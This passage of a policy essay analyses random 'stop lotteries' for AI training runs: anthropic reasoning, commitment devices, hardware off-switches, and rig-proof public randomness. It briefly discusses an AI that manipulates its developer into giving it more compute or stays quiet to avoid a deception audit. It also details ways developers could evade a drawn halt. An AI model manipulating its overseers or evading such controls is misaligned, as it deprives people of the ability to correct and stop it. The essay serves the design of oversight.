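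- The stop has to last. If the company could start again a month later with a new draw, only 0.01% of the weight would see both attempts stopped.

### Is it worth having some branches survive?

The draw adds less than one percentage point to the total chance of survival. In general it adds the stop probability multiplied by the chance that the run is deadly, so it cannot add more than the stop probability. Anyone who thought a run was 99.9% likely to kill everyone should want to cancel it, which would raise the chance of survival by about a hundred times as much.

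The reply is that a developer convinced its run is safe might accept a 1% chance of being stopped but refuse to cancel the run. This reason for holding a lottery applies even if there is only one world, because a 1% chance of escaping extinction is valuable there too. Many-worlds strengthens the case only for people who care about more than the total weight of the good outcomes.

In *If You Existed in Multiple Universes*, a Lit Hub extract from his 2019 book, the physicist Sean Carroll argues that quantum branching shouldn't change how people make choices. If people simply added up the good in every branch, the most virtuous act would be to build a machine that measured electrons all day, because each measurement would double the number of universes, even though no one's life would change. Carroll instead multiplies the good in each branch by its weight. Splitting then adds no value, and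 people should choose as they would in a single world governed by chance.

Someone could still prefer a certainty that 1% of branches survive to a 1% chance that all of them do, just as a person whose whole family is in danger may care especially that at least one of them lives. But splitting also makes it more certain that some branches end in catastrophe, and a person who gives extra weight to there being at least one good outcome might have to do the same for there being at least one terrible one.

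A more damaging objection is that some branches would probably survive without a lottery, since quantum events happen all the time anyway. Sempere later added a note to his post saying he was "no longer as excited", partly because there are so many branches that one more split would almost never decide whether any survived. The note also mentions that molecular noise affects how parents' DNA is mixed, so different branches may come to contain different people. One defence of the idea is that computers suppress this kind of noise, and a training run already under way may well end the same way in nearly all branches. Nobody knows how much the branches differ over the few months that matter.

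Correlated risk also lowers the 75% figure. If there is an 80% chance that Sempere's two branches either both survive or both don't, the chance that at least one survives is only 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 55%. Stopping the run avoids much of this problem, because a branch that never finishes the run doesn't face that run's danger, however alike the branches are. It still faces every other danger, including the same model trained by a company or country outside the draw. If there were a 90% chance of that, only 0.1% of branches would avoid the model's danger, rather than the full 1% that stopped.

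### The collider card draw

Long before either post, the physicists Nielsen and Ninomiya designed a stop lottery for a machine, for a different reason. *Search for Effect of Influence from Future in Large Hadron Collider* (2007) proposes a theory in which the future can influence the past. Histories that contain many Higgs particles are improbable, so a machine that would produce many of them should meet with bad luck first. As evidence, they cited the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, which Congress cancelled after a quarter of the tunnel had been built. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN would be the next such machine.

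They proposed that CERN draw a card from a large stack. Most cards would allow it to use the collider freely, a few would limit the collider's energy or rate of collisions, and one might close it. If the theory was right, a restrictive card would be drawn despite enormous odds against it, and CERN would lose its collider because of the draw instead of, say, an explosion.

The two physicists worked out how likely the closing card should be. Let a be the chance that the collider fails for ordinary reasons, r the chance that the theory is right, and d the extra damage an accident would do, in multiples of the collider's price. The probability that keeps the average loss lowest is

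p = √(ard) − a,

which is above zero only if r is greater than a/d. For example, if a is 1 in 10,000, r is 1 in 1,000 and d is 10, the best p is 0.0009, and the average loss falls from 1.2% of the collider's price to 0.4%. The card has to be roughly as likely as an ordinary failure, or more so. Otherwise the predicted bad luck would usually arrive as an accident before the card could do any good.

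They also wanted the draw to be a convincing test, so the card had to be very rare. They suggested odds of about five in a million, based on the standard of proof that physicists use for new particles. At a price of 3.3 billion Swiss francs, the average cost would be about 17,000 francs. The two aims conflict, since an ordinary failure may be far more likely than five in a million.

In a later paper, *Test of Effect from Future in Large Hadron Collider; A Proposal*, Nielsen and Ninomiya (2008) made mild limits much more likely than severe ones and split the small chance of a restriction between a card game and a quantum generator. In *Card game restriction in LHC can only be successful!*, Nielsen and Ninomiya (2009) argued that a card would persuade people where an accident wouldn't, because everybody would know the card's exact odds and nobody could blame bad management. They also mentioned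 Iain Stewart's proposal to let random numbers determine pauses. In *An iterated search for influence from the future*, Stewart (2007) analysed repeated draws and concluded that the influence would not show up in their statistics.

Nielsen and Ninomiya admitted that the closing card might come up by pure chance, but they understated the problem. One of their illustrations gives the theory one chance in a million of being right. A card with odds of five in a million would then come up by luck about five times as often as through any influence from the future, so even if CERN drew it, the theory would have at most a 17% chance of being true. *LHC card games* (Silagadze, 2010) defends the proposal half-seriously. CERN ran the collider without drawing a card, and its physicists announced the discovery of the Higgs particle in 2012.

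### What survivors may infer from a stop

Drawing a closing card would have been at least some evidence for the collider theory, because the theory changes the odds of drawing one. But a quantum draw on a training run has the same odds whether the run is deadly or harmless, so we would expect about as many stops in 1,000 separate worlds with the deadly run from the earlier example as in 1,000 with a harmless one.

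| Type of run | Draw stops it | Run finishes and people survive | Run finishes and everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly | 10 | 1 | 989 |
| Harmless | 10 | 990 | 0 |

Of the 11 deadly-run worlds with survivors, the draw stopped the run in 10, which gives the 91% figure. But the draw stopped the run in 20 worlds overall, and the run would have been deadly in only half of them. People who thought beforehand that the run was 50% likely to be deadly should still think so after a stop.

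Vladimir Nesov reached the same conclusion with a thought experiment in *No Anthropic Evidence*. A hidden coin toss decides whether a gun is loaded. The player then tosses another coin repeatedly, and the first tails triggers the gun. Quitting before then carries a 75% chance of being shot. A run of 1,000 heads is equally likely whether or not the gun is loaded, so it isn't evidence of a loaded gun, even though a player with a loaded gun could only be alive to see heads. The risk of continuing is still 50%, so the player should keep going.

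Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that, in general, what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not in itself on whether they could easily have had different evidence.

The opposite answer comes from the self-sampling assumption, under which people reason about their own existence as if they had been picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. If many-worlds is true, observers exist in every branch where anyone survives. With branches weighted as before, 91% of the observers after the draw see a stop if the run was deadly, and 1% do if it was harmless. Someone who initially thought the run was 50% likely to be deadly should therefore be 99% sure that it was after seeing a stop.

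One commenter on Nesov's post used similar reasoning. Suppose the hidden coin is ordinary and the player makes two quantum tosses. If the gun is loaded, one copy of the player survives, having seen two heads. If the gun is empty, four copies survive, only one of whom has seen two heads. By this count, a player who sees two heads should think the gun is loaded with probability 4/5.

The 99% figure depends on who counts as an observer. It drops to 66% if observers also include everyone alive before the draw, and if as many people live before the draw as would live after it without a disaster. If only one world exists, the self-sampling assumption gives 50% too, because a world with a stopped deadly run contains as many people as one with a stopped harmless run.

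Under the self-indication assumption, people should reason as if they had been picked at random from all the observers who might have existed. A hypothesis then becomes more probable in proportion to the number of observers it implies. Deadly runs leave only 1.1% as many survivors, so before learning the result of the draw, survivors should put the chance of a deadly run at about 1.1%. Learning that the draw stopped the run then multiplies the odds by 91, which brings the chance back to exactly 50%.

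Both rules have strange implications. The self-sampling assumption implies that humanity will probably end sooner than other evidence suggests, because people alive today would be unusually early in a long history. The self-indication assumption favours a theory with a trillion times more people than its rival by a factor of a trillion, before any evidence is considered. For the draw, though, the self-indication assumption agrees with the simple count of worlds, which is a good reason to prefer its answer here.

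Using stops as evidence of danger would also have odd practical consequences. After an early breakdown at the collider, Yudkowsky (2008) asked in *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?* how many failures in a row should make people suspect that it would destroy the world if it worked. If 100 were enough, he asked, should people keep it ready and try to fire it only after a nuclear attack or an economic crash, so that people would survive only in branches where neither had happened?

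The choice of rule also matters when a run finishes. If everyone is still alive, the simple count of worlds gives a 0.1% chance that the run was deadly and people were lucky, while the self-sampling assumption gives about 8%. Miller and Turchin, in *Quantum Immortality*, point out that the difference could affect how survivors invest. If the survivors had been right about the danger and lived through it by luck, AI would probably be very powerful, and shares in a company like Microsoft would be a better bet than if they had overestimated AI.

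## What would make a drawn stop binding

Suppose a weekly draw orders the run in the earlier example to halt after eight of its twelve weeks. The run costs 100 in computing and will earn 150 if it finishes. The developer has already spent 67 and would spend another 33 to finish, so obeying the draw means giving up 117. The developer's investors want the run to continue, and so may a government that worries about foreign rivals. Even the verifier thinks the run is probably harmless.

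Evidence makes a stop easier to accept because it gives people a new reason to stop. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez recounts how regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of a second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. Perez notes that the United States was the last of the main aviation regulators to act, but only two days after China. A random draw gives no new reason to stop, so anyone who thought the run should continue before the draw has the same grounds for thinking so afterwards. Employees who would refuse to work on a run they believed dangerous may see no point in refusing to work on one stopped by a draw.

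The draw also deters less if developers expect to get away with ignoring some halts. If they think they can escape half of them without penalty, a stop probability of 0.2 deters only as much as one of 0.1 would if every halt were enforced. To restore deterrence, the verifier must double the probability to 0.4, which also doubles the number of harmless runs ordered to halt.

### Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance

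The economist Thomas Schelling studied a related problem in nuclear strategy. An enemy may doubt a government's threat to answer any attack with all-out nuclear war, because carrying it out would destroy the government too. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling described a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which the government takes a step, such as moving troops towards a border, that raises the risk of accident or panic starting a war neither side chose. A government may be willing to run a small risk of catastrophe even if it would never choose a certain one.

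Chance helps Schelling's government by making the threat smaller and by taking the final decision out of the government's hands. A random stop has only the first advantage, because somebody still has to shut the run down after a stop is drawn. To get the second, the designers need the run to halt unless people take difficult or costly steps to prevent it.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It distinguishes between increasing the penalty for breaking a promise and making the promise difficult or impossible to break, which it calls a foreclosure guarantee. Charters and deposits increase the penalty for ignoring a draw, while some hardware could come close to a foreclosure guarantee.

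### Public promises and company charters

The easiest commitment device is a prominent public promise. The forum post *Proposal* suggests that companies promise in advance how they will respond if an AI agent tries to persuade them to improve it further. The company would cut the system off from the internet, stop training it for perhaps four months, and audit it for signs of deception. The worry is that a badly aligned AI that needs more computing power could get it by persuading its developer to supply it. The promise would not apply if the AI made the argument only because somebody had prompted it to.

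An AI that knew about the promise would have a reason not to make the argument, so the promise could work without the company ever having to pause. The post's author thinks a company would be more than 50% likely to keep the promise in some form, because employees would come to believe in it and outsiders would press the company to follow through.

A promise to obey a draw would have less of this support, because employees would have to defend a halt they thought unnecessary. The author also expected the leading company to be more than four months ahead, but Amodei now says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One advantage of the draw over this trigger is that an AI can't change the result by what it says or withholds, whereas it can avoid an audit by keeping quiet.

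A company can put the promise in its charter, which is harder to change than a policy. Anthropic's board could amend its Responsible Scaling Policy on its own. In Delaware, where most large American companies register, changing a charter generally also takes a shareholder vote, which a company can arrange in a few weeks. A developer that kept its saved copies of the model could therefore change its charter in time to resume a run halted in week eight.

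The charter could give an outsider a special share with a veto over any change to the clause. But an outsider who owns a large stake in the company has a financial reason to allow a change, and one with no stake may not want a long court fight. Directors also owe duties to shareholders, who may sue if the company gives up a valuable run without evidence that it is dangerous.

### Contracts and forfeitable deposits

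A contract with the verifier could require the developer to place a deposit with a third party and lose it if the developer ignores a halt. To make obeying worthwhile after eight weeks, the deposit in the example must exceed 117, more than the whole run costs in computing. The required deposit rises as the run goes on because less spending remains, and with one week to go it must exceed 142. If the verifier discovers only half of all violations, and only after the run has finished, the deposit must be twice as large.

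The odds of the draw don't affect these amounts, because a developer that has just lost the draw faces a certain halt. The odds matter earlier, when the developer is deciding whether to start the run.

Patell and Guest describe two further difficulties that would apply to deposits. First, a sum that looks enormous today may look trivial beside what powerful AI could earn. If the finished model turned out to be worth 1,500 instead of 150, a deposit of 150 would not deter the developer. Second, the people in charge change, and a deposit large enough for today's chief executive may be too small for a successor who cares more about winning.

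Developers have other creditors. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Suppliers and lenders with that much at stake would press a developer to finish its runs, and they might object to a large deposit they could not claim in a bankruptcy.

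The parties to the contract can cancel it in a day if they all prefer to continue the run. The contract can prevent this by naming a beneficiary, such as a charity, that receives the deposit after a violation and must consent to any change. The developer might then go to court to avoid losing the deposit. American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract term that punishes a breach instead of compensating for it, and it's hard to say what loss anyone suffers when a developer finishes a harmless run.

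### Antitrust limits on joint stops

A draw covering several developers would spread the burden, but a private agreement to hold one could be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade, and when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the deal without considering its justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a contract among AI companies to pause would risk this treatment. If each company instead signed separately with one auditor, the arrangement would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still reduce another's output.

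Felstead points out that the notification duties, verification and penalties for defectors that make a pause effective would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an illegal agreement. Safety may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A company that lost an antitrust suit over a pause could owe three times the plaintiff's damages.

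Some specialists are less worried. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, the division's former head, as saying legitimate safety work needs no exemption. The enforcers' 2014 statement on sharing cyber-threat information could be a model for some of this work, but it doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development.

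Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called the request "moat-digging" because he suspects that the established companies want protection from new competitors. An existing law on joint research offers only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

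A lottery that paused one company in five would be harder to defend than a pause after a failed test, because the companies could not point to a danger in the model they had agreed to hold back. A single developer could avoid the problem by signing up with a verifier regardless of what its rivals do, but it alone would then be at a competitive disadvantage. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute, since companies that obey a legal duty to stop are not conspiring.

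### A statute and an independent supervisor

A statute can bind every developer in a country, but few AI laws come close to this. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contained binding requirements to stop something. Just one of those requirements applies to general-purpose models. The European Union's AI Act lets the Commission make a company restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover models on the market, so they would not halt a training run.

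California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down a training run, the resulting model and every derivative they controlled. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a defined type of incident. A random draw is not such an incident, so a random stop would need its own legal basis.

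A dispute over oil drilling shows why the statute should spell out the draw. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the Interior Department banned deepwater drilling for six months. A district court blocked the ban because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. An agency that used a general safety power to halt a run chosen by lot could give a judge even less reason for stopping that particular run. If Congress required the draw by statute, the judge would mainly have to decide whether the agency had followed the law, though the developer might still claim compensation for lost property.

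Congress has imposed heavy burdens by lottery before, as when it let a draw decide which young men the army would call up for the Vietnam War. Repealing a law on random stops would take months or years, but a president who disliked it could tell officials to stop enforcing it within a day, so an independent supervisor would have to enforce the law.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want such a supervisor to be neither paid by the company nor answerable to it. They compare the power to stop with stock exchange trading halts, which take effect when prices fall to a level fixed in advance, so nobody has to decide in a panic. The supervisor should carry out a random stop just as mechanically, with no power to waive it, because the company would offer a good reason for a waiver every time.

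They also argue that a power to stop is only a claim until somebody has used or tested it while outsiders watched. With a 1% weekly draw, a developer that does two twelve-week runs a year would face a real halt only once every four or five years. The supervisor would therefore need drills, such as halting a small run and timing the halt.

### Treaties

A national law can't halt a run in another country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the scale of training and tracks AI chips. Under the draft treaty text in *Chip Use Verification*, from If Anyone Builds It, an international agency could order owners to switch off their chips if the available checks can't rule out their use for forbidden training. Inspectors or other approved methods would then confirm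 that the chips stayed off.

Any country can leave a treaty, usually after giving notice. The United States announced its withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in December 2001 and left six months later. In Gan's model, a country that breaks out two years into a pause needs only 5.7 months to catch up. A six-month notice period therefore gives the other side useful warning only if inspections continue until the last day. *AI breakout time* suggests designing the pause around the time a violator would need to catch up.

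If a drawn stop halted only one country's run, that country would have the strongest reason to withdraw from the treaty just when the treaty required it to stop. A joint draw that halted both countries' runs would avoid this, though the country that was behind might still feel it had lost its chance to catch up.

Opinions differ on whether countries would keep such an agreement. In Mint, an economist, a statistician and a philosopher who argue that a long pause is feasible point out that governments deal with each other repeatedly, so the future losses from breaking an agreement may outweigh the immediate gain. Patell and Guest observe that this kind of accountability works only if other states can respond later. If a finished model gave its owner a lasting advantage, other states might be unable to respond. The argument from repeated dealings is therefore weakest for the models that most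 need a binding stop.

### Hardware that stops by default

All the methods so far need someone to act after the draw, by suing, fining or sending inspectors. Hardware can instead make a run stop unless someone acts to keep it going. Perez found the same principle in an 1898 London railway rule book, which told a train driver who had stopped at a warning explosion on the track to treat silence afterwards as a danger signal.

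#### Licences that lapse

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes chips that work only while they have a current licence. The process has five steps:

1. When the chip powers on, its usage allowance is zero.
2. A small circuit on the chip, called a security block, generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip's use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a secret key.
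4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring. If the signature is valid, the block adds to the allowance.
5. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block disables the part of the chip that it controls.

A fresh random number each time prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. Petrie chose licences that expire because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

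A weekly draw would fit this system because the authoriser could issue each week's licences only after the draw. If the draw selected the run to stop, the chips would stop when their old licences ran out. Because the allowance counts operations, the authoriser could also hold a draw after each fixed amount of computing. Licences must last long enough to keep the chips running through a network failure, which Petrie suggests means days, so the run could continue for that long after a draw selected it to stop.

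The weakness is that a licence covers a chip rather than a particular training run. Withholding it to halt one model's training would prevent the chip from answering customers' questions with an older model. A developer could also move the run to other licensed chips unless the authoriser knew what each chip was being used for.

#### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

An owner might try to remove the lock by editing the chip. To make this harder, Petrie proposes scattering thousands of security blocks across the chip, each controlling something it needs, such as a circuit for addition or for routing data. One block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5% of the transistors on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Attackers, who usually have to find only one weakness, would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging neighbouring circuits, and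 repeat the work on every chip.

Petrie is mainly concerned with a secret project that has about a billion dollars to spend. Defending against a government with physical access to the chips is a more ambitious goal. A thief who stole the secret keys could unlock every chip at once, so Petrie recommends splitting control of the keys among several parties. The design would be built into new chips and would not affect those already in data centres. As a quicker first step, Petrie has proposed an off-switch in the firmware of chips that already have security hardware, though it would be easier to attack.

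#### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would let a chip follow detailed rules instead of only switching on or off. A separate "guarantee processor" would sit with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure, check the chip's work against the rules, and give outsiders verifiable statements about what the chip had done. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) mentions limits on the size of training runs as one use. Several countries could jointly set and update the rules through a cryptographically secure process.

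These rules could include the draw. After each fixed amount of training, the chip would read a public random number and stop that run if the number fell in the losing range. It could still run older models. This comes closest to Schelling's threat, since no official would have to order the halt or refuse a licence. The countries that update the rules could still undo it as soon as enough of them agreed.

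Rival countries would also have to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest fitting two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. International inspectors would oversee the factories and examine perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If somebody slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. A government that needed only a few doctored devices would probably have none of them sampled.

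#### The hardwired pause

The October 2026 plan for a "hardwired pause" would switch factories to chips that can run AI models but not train them. Co-authors William Fithian and Wesley Holliday describe the steps in Nautilus. The United States and China agree to pause, on condition that each can check the other. Factories then switch to the new "inference-only" chips, which restrict the operations that training needs. Meanwhile, governments register the old chips and check that nobody is training on them. The old chips are retired as the new ones arrive.

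The plan depends on chipmaking having few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML makes all the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it relies on mirrors from one German company. *Building the Pause Button*, by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, says that ASML's machines already have remote kill switches, mainly in case of an invasion of Taiwan. Fithian also thinks cheating would be hard to hide, since training OpenAI's Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months.

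This pause would be much harder to undo than a contract or a law, because a government that changed its mind would have to make training chips again. But it doesn't suit a draw that lets most runs finish, because those runs need chips that can train. The plan could help enforce a random stop during the changeover, when governments would already be registering and checking the old chips.

| Hardware | Status in late 2026 |
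|---|---|
| Security modules that check which software may run | In use in iPhones and data centres |
| Secure cryptographic modules in Nvidia's training chips | In use |
| Chips with one model's weights etched in | A first product exists |
| Off-switch in the firmware of existing AI chips | Proposal |
| Thousands of security blocks on each chip | Design |
| FlexHEGs | Design |
| Inference-only chips for frontier models, on a large scale | Proposal |

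According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, the first product with a model's weights etched into it is Taalas's HC1, which runs a small Meta model. Such chips haven't been attractive for the largest models because developers replace those models so often, but a pause would remove that problem.

### Appeals and restarting

A developer appealing against an ordinary safety order disputes the danger. That argument makes no sense against a drawn stop, because being drawn is not evidence that a run is dangerous. The developer could still object that its run should not have been in the draw, that the supervisor used the wrong odds, or that a flag came from a faulty test. Most of these are questions of fact that a tribunal could settle in days.

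The halt should stay in force during the appeal. Otherwise, a developer with four weeks of training left could finish the run by prolonging the appeal for four weeks. Perez describes a dispute, lasting more than five years, over whether LinkedIn could block a company from copying its data. The supervisor should keep a sealed copy of the weights until the appeal is over, so that a developer that wins can resume training from them and has lost only time.

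Safety regulators normally let a stopped activity resume once somebody has fixed the problem. The 737 MAX returned to service after new software, new pilot training and a fresh review. A harmless run stopped by a draw has no fault to fix, so the rules must specify in advance whether it can ever continue. If the stop is permanent, they must also cover what the developer may do next. Otherwise the developer could delete the run, start an almost identical one the following week, and argue that the order covered only the old one.

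The drilling case shows that this is plausible. The Interior Department withdrew the ban that the court had blocked and issued another with the same effect, and an appeals court held that this was not contempt because the injunction covered only the original measure. A drawn stop should therefore name the weights, any models derived from them, and similar runs for a fixed period. American regulators have ordered companies to delete models before, but relied on the companies' sworn statements that they had complied.

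If the stop is temporary, restarting can be dangerous, because computing power keeps growing during the wait and the developer can then move faster. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* works through an example using cumulative hazard, which is roughly the danger added up over time. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 during the wait and saves 0.201 later, because the developer gets through the dangerous stages more quickly. A pause that begins after month 12.8 adds more hazard than it saves. Even the early pause might increase the total if moving twice as fast more than doubled the danger. A draw would set the timing at random, so temporary stops would reduce the danger in some runs and increase it in others.

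### How people could abuse the power to stop

A government that can reliably stop a run after a draw can also stop one without it. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from two of its models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone, and full access returned only on 1 July. The government cited national security but didn't publish the order or disclose a specific finding. It used export controls because it had no law for stopping AI. If it had held the keys to Anthropic's chips, it would not have needed the company's cooperation.

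The danger is greater between countries. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one bloc designed the licensing system for another's chips, it might hide a flaw that let it restrict those chips. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the keys would disable the chips for good. Companies could also profit from a stop, because a hardwired pause would protect the owners of approved models from new rivals. Three of the plan's authors concede that these owners could become privileged monopolists unless regulators prevent it.

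Splitting the keys helps, but for a fixed number of key holders, better protection against ignored halts means worse protection against malicious ones. Suppose five parties hold keys and a licence needs four signatures. Four of them would have to cheat to keep a halted run going, but any two could shut down every chip by refusing to sign. If a licence needs three signatures, it takes three parties to do either. With five key holders, the two numbers always add up to six. Adding key holders with opposing interests improves both protections but slows decisions.

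A public draw limits abuse because an official who has to follow it can't choose the target, and everybody can see that a halt without a matching result is illegitimate. But the official might still influence the flags. In the earlier example, a flag at the end of week six raised the chance of a halt over the rest of the run from 6% to 47%, so a government that wanted to hurt a company would only need to arrange a failed test. The right to appeal against a flag therefore matters more than the right to appeal against the draw.

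The objection is strongest against off-switches that one government controls, and much weaker against a deposit, which can only cost a company money. A scheme could start with deposits and a statute, and add hardware off-switches only for the largest clusters once several parties shared the keys. It should also limit the power to stop computation to training. In June, customers lost models they were already using, whereas a developer that lost a draw could keep its existing models running and use the idle chips for them.

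## How to run a draw that no party can rig

A public draw limits abuse only if nobody can control its result. Kavousi, Wang and Jovanovic, in *SoK*, a survey of methods for producing public randomness, list four properties that such a source needs. For a random stop, they amount to this:

- Nobody can predict the result before the developer registers its run. Otherwise the developer would register only runs that it knew would survive.
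- Nobody can bias the result, whether towards a halt or away from one.
- Anyone can check the result afterwards.
- The numbers keep coming, because a developer that expects a halt could gain by blocking the draw.

### Why a trusted operator is not enough

Eddie Tipton was the information security director of the association that ran Hot Lotto, a lottery shared by several American states. The computer that drew the numbers had no internet connection and stood in a locked glass room that people could enter only in pairs and on camera. In December 2010, a ticket Tipton had bought won a jackpot of about $14 million. He never collected it because the lottery refused to pay an anonymous claimant. In 2017, he confessed to installing code that let him predict the winning numbers.

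An audit missed the code on a Wisconsin machine because somebody installed it after a security firm had finished its inspection, according to the ABA Journal. On three days of the year, the code switched to a method Tipton knew, and otherwise it left the draws alone. Investigators proved the fraud by running the recovered program and getting the same winning numbers. They were lucky to have it, because the lottery association had wiped the other machines they found from that period when it retired them, according to an interview published by A&E.

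A large training run is worth far more than that jackpot, so a draw that can halt one needs better protection than a locked room. Having a respected public body supply the random numbers doesn't solve the problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs a randomness beacon, a service that generates random numbers from quantum measurements and publishes them at regular intervals. Dharanikota, Jensen and colleagues (2020), in *Breeding unicorns*, point out that users have to trust such an operator blindly, because a carefully chosen number can look just like a random one. An operator could also withhold numbers it disliked. A Chinese developer would be unlikely to accept a halt based on numbers from an American agency.

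### Commit and reveal

Parties that distrust each other can generate the random number together. Suppose a developer, a verifier and a rival developer each choose a secret number from 0 to 99. They add the three numbers, keep the last two digits, and halt the run if the result is below 5, so the run has a 5% chance of being stopped.

If the three parties just announced their numbers, the last to speak could choose the result. So each party first publishes a commitment, which is a cryptographic fingerprint (or hash) of its number combined with a long random string. The fingerprint fixes the number without disclosing it, and the random string prevents others from finding the number by testing all 100 possibilities. Once all three commitments are public, the parties reveal their numbers and random strings and check them against the fingerprints. The sum is random if everyone reveals and at least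 one party chose its number at random and kept it secret until then.

But the last party to reveal can still cheat. Suppose the verifier reveals 61 and the rival 17, and the developer has 24. The total is 102, so the result is 2 and the run must halt. The developer says its computer has crashed and reveals nothing. If the others leave out the missing number, the result is 78 and the run continues. If they repeat the draw, the run has a 95% chance of continuing. Either way, a developer that does this whenever it would have to halt cuts its chance of a halt from 5% to 0.05², or 0.25%. A rival that revealed last could use the same trick to raise the chance of a halt to 9.75%.

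Fining parties that withhold their numbers helps only if the fine is large enough. The developer in the earlier example gives up 117 by obeying a halt after eight weeks, so it would pay any fine below about 111 for a 95% chance of escape. The fine would also hit a party whose computer really had crashed. Participants in the blockchain Ethereum also lose a reward if they withhold, but withholding can still be profitable, according to Bonneau's *Randomness beacons in theory and practice* (2025). *Commit-Reveal²* (2025) proposes randomising the order of revealing so that nobody can arrange in advance to be last, but the developer may still be last by chance.

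### Threshold beacons

A better remedy is to make each party's contribution replaceable. The best-known example is drand, a free beacon that a group of companies and universities called the League of Entropy has run since 2019. It works as follows:

1. At the start, the operators jointly create a secret signing key in pieces, so that nobody ever holds the whole key.
2. For each numbered round, every operator signs the round number with its piece.
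3. Once enough operators have signed, anyone can combine their partial signatures into a full one. In 2023 this took 12 of the 22 operators, according to drand (2023).
4. Hashing the full signature gives the random value for the round.

The full signature depends only on the key and the round number, so any 12 operators produce the same one. An operator that withholds its part doesn't affect the result as long as enough others sign. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, even if they got it from someone they don't trust.

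According to drand's *Security Model*, 12 colluding operators could work out every future value but couldn't change any of them. For a random stop, predicting the values would be almost as bad as choosing them, because a developer in league with the 12 could keep adjusting its registration until it found one that would survive. Cryptographers call this grinding, which *Taming Iterative Grinding Attacks on Blockchain Beacons* (Gaži, Quader and Russell, 2025) defines as resampling the outcome several times and picking the best. With a 5% stop probability, the first attempt would usually succeed.

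The operators are also less independent than they look, because they run the same software. In February 2025 one of them reported a serious flaw that had been in the software since June 2024, and the maintainers issued a fix the next day. In *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*, McClurg (2025) is confident that nobody had exploited the flaw on any major installation, because an attack would have been obvious.

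### Delay functions

A threshold beacon relies on most of its operators being honest, or at least not colluding. If the only parties are an American bloc and a Chinese one, there's no such majority to rely on. *Good things come to those who wait* (Bonneau, Bünz and colleagues, 2024) shows that a fair coin toss without an honest majority requires some form of delay function.

A verifiable delay function takes a long time to compute, however many computers work on it, because each step needs the result of the one before. Anyone can check the answer quickly. Suppose that between noon and one o'clock each bloc publishes a random number, without committing to it beforehand. They then combine the numbers and feed them into a function that takes 24 hours to compute. A bloc that waits until 12:59 can see the other's number but can't work out before one o'clock how its own choice would affect the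 result. It also gains nothing by withholding its number. The result is fair as long as at least one bloc honestly picks its number at random.

The protection fails if one bloc can compute the function more than 24 times faster than expected, so the designers need a wide safety margin. A bloc with somewhat faster machines couldn't change the result, but it could still learn it some hours early, which would give a developer time to hide a copy of its weights. Someone must also do the computation for every draw. A day's wait matters little for a run that lasts months, so a delay function suits a treaty between rivals, while a scheme within one country could use drand.

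### One draw from start to finish

Suppose a developer registers a run on Monday 4 January 2027, and a single draw a week later will halt it with probability 5%.

1. **Register the run.** The developer files the planned amount of computing, the chips it will use, and a fingerprint of its code, data and starting weights. The verifier publishes the entry with a time and a registration number. The fingerprint keeps the details secret but prevents the developer from substituting a different run later.
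2. **Fix the odds.** The entry records the 5%, which follows from a published formula for deterring risky runs and not from an official's judgement of this one.
3. **Name a future beacon value.** A standing rule picks noon, Universal Time, on the following Monday, 11 January. The entry names drand's quicknet network by its official identifier, which drand's *Getting Started* lists. Quicknet issues a value every three seconds. By the start time that the code library Garaga gives, noon on 11 January comes 106,865,433 seconds after the network began. Dividing by three and adding one gives round 35,621,812.
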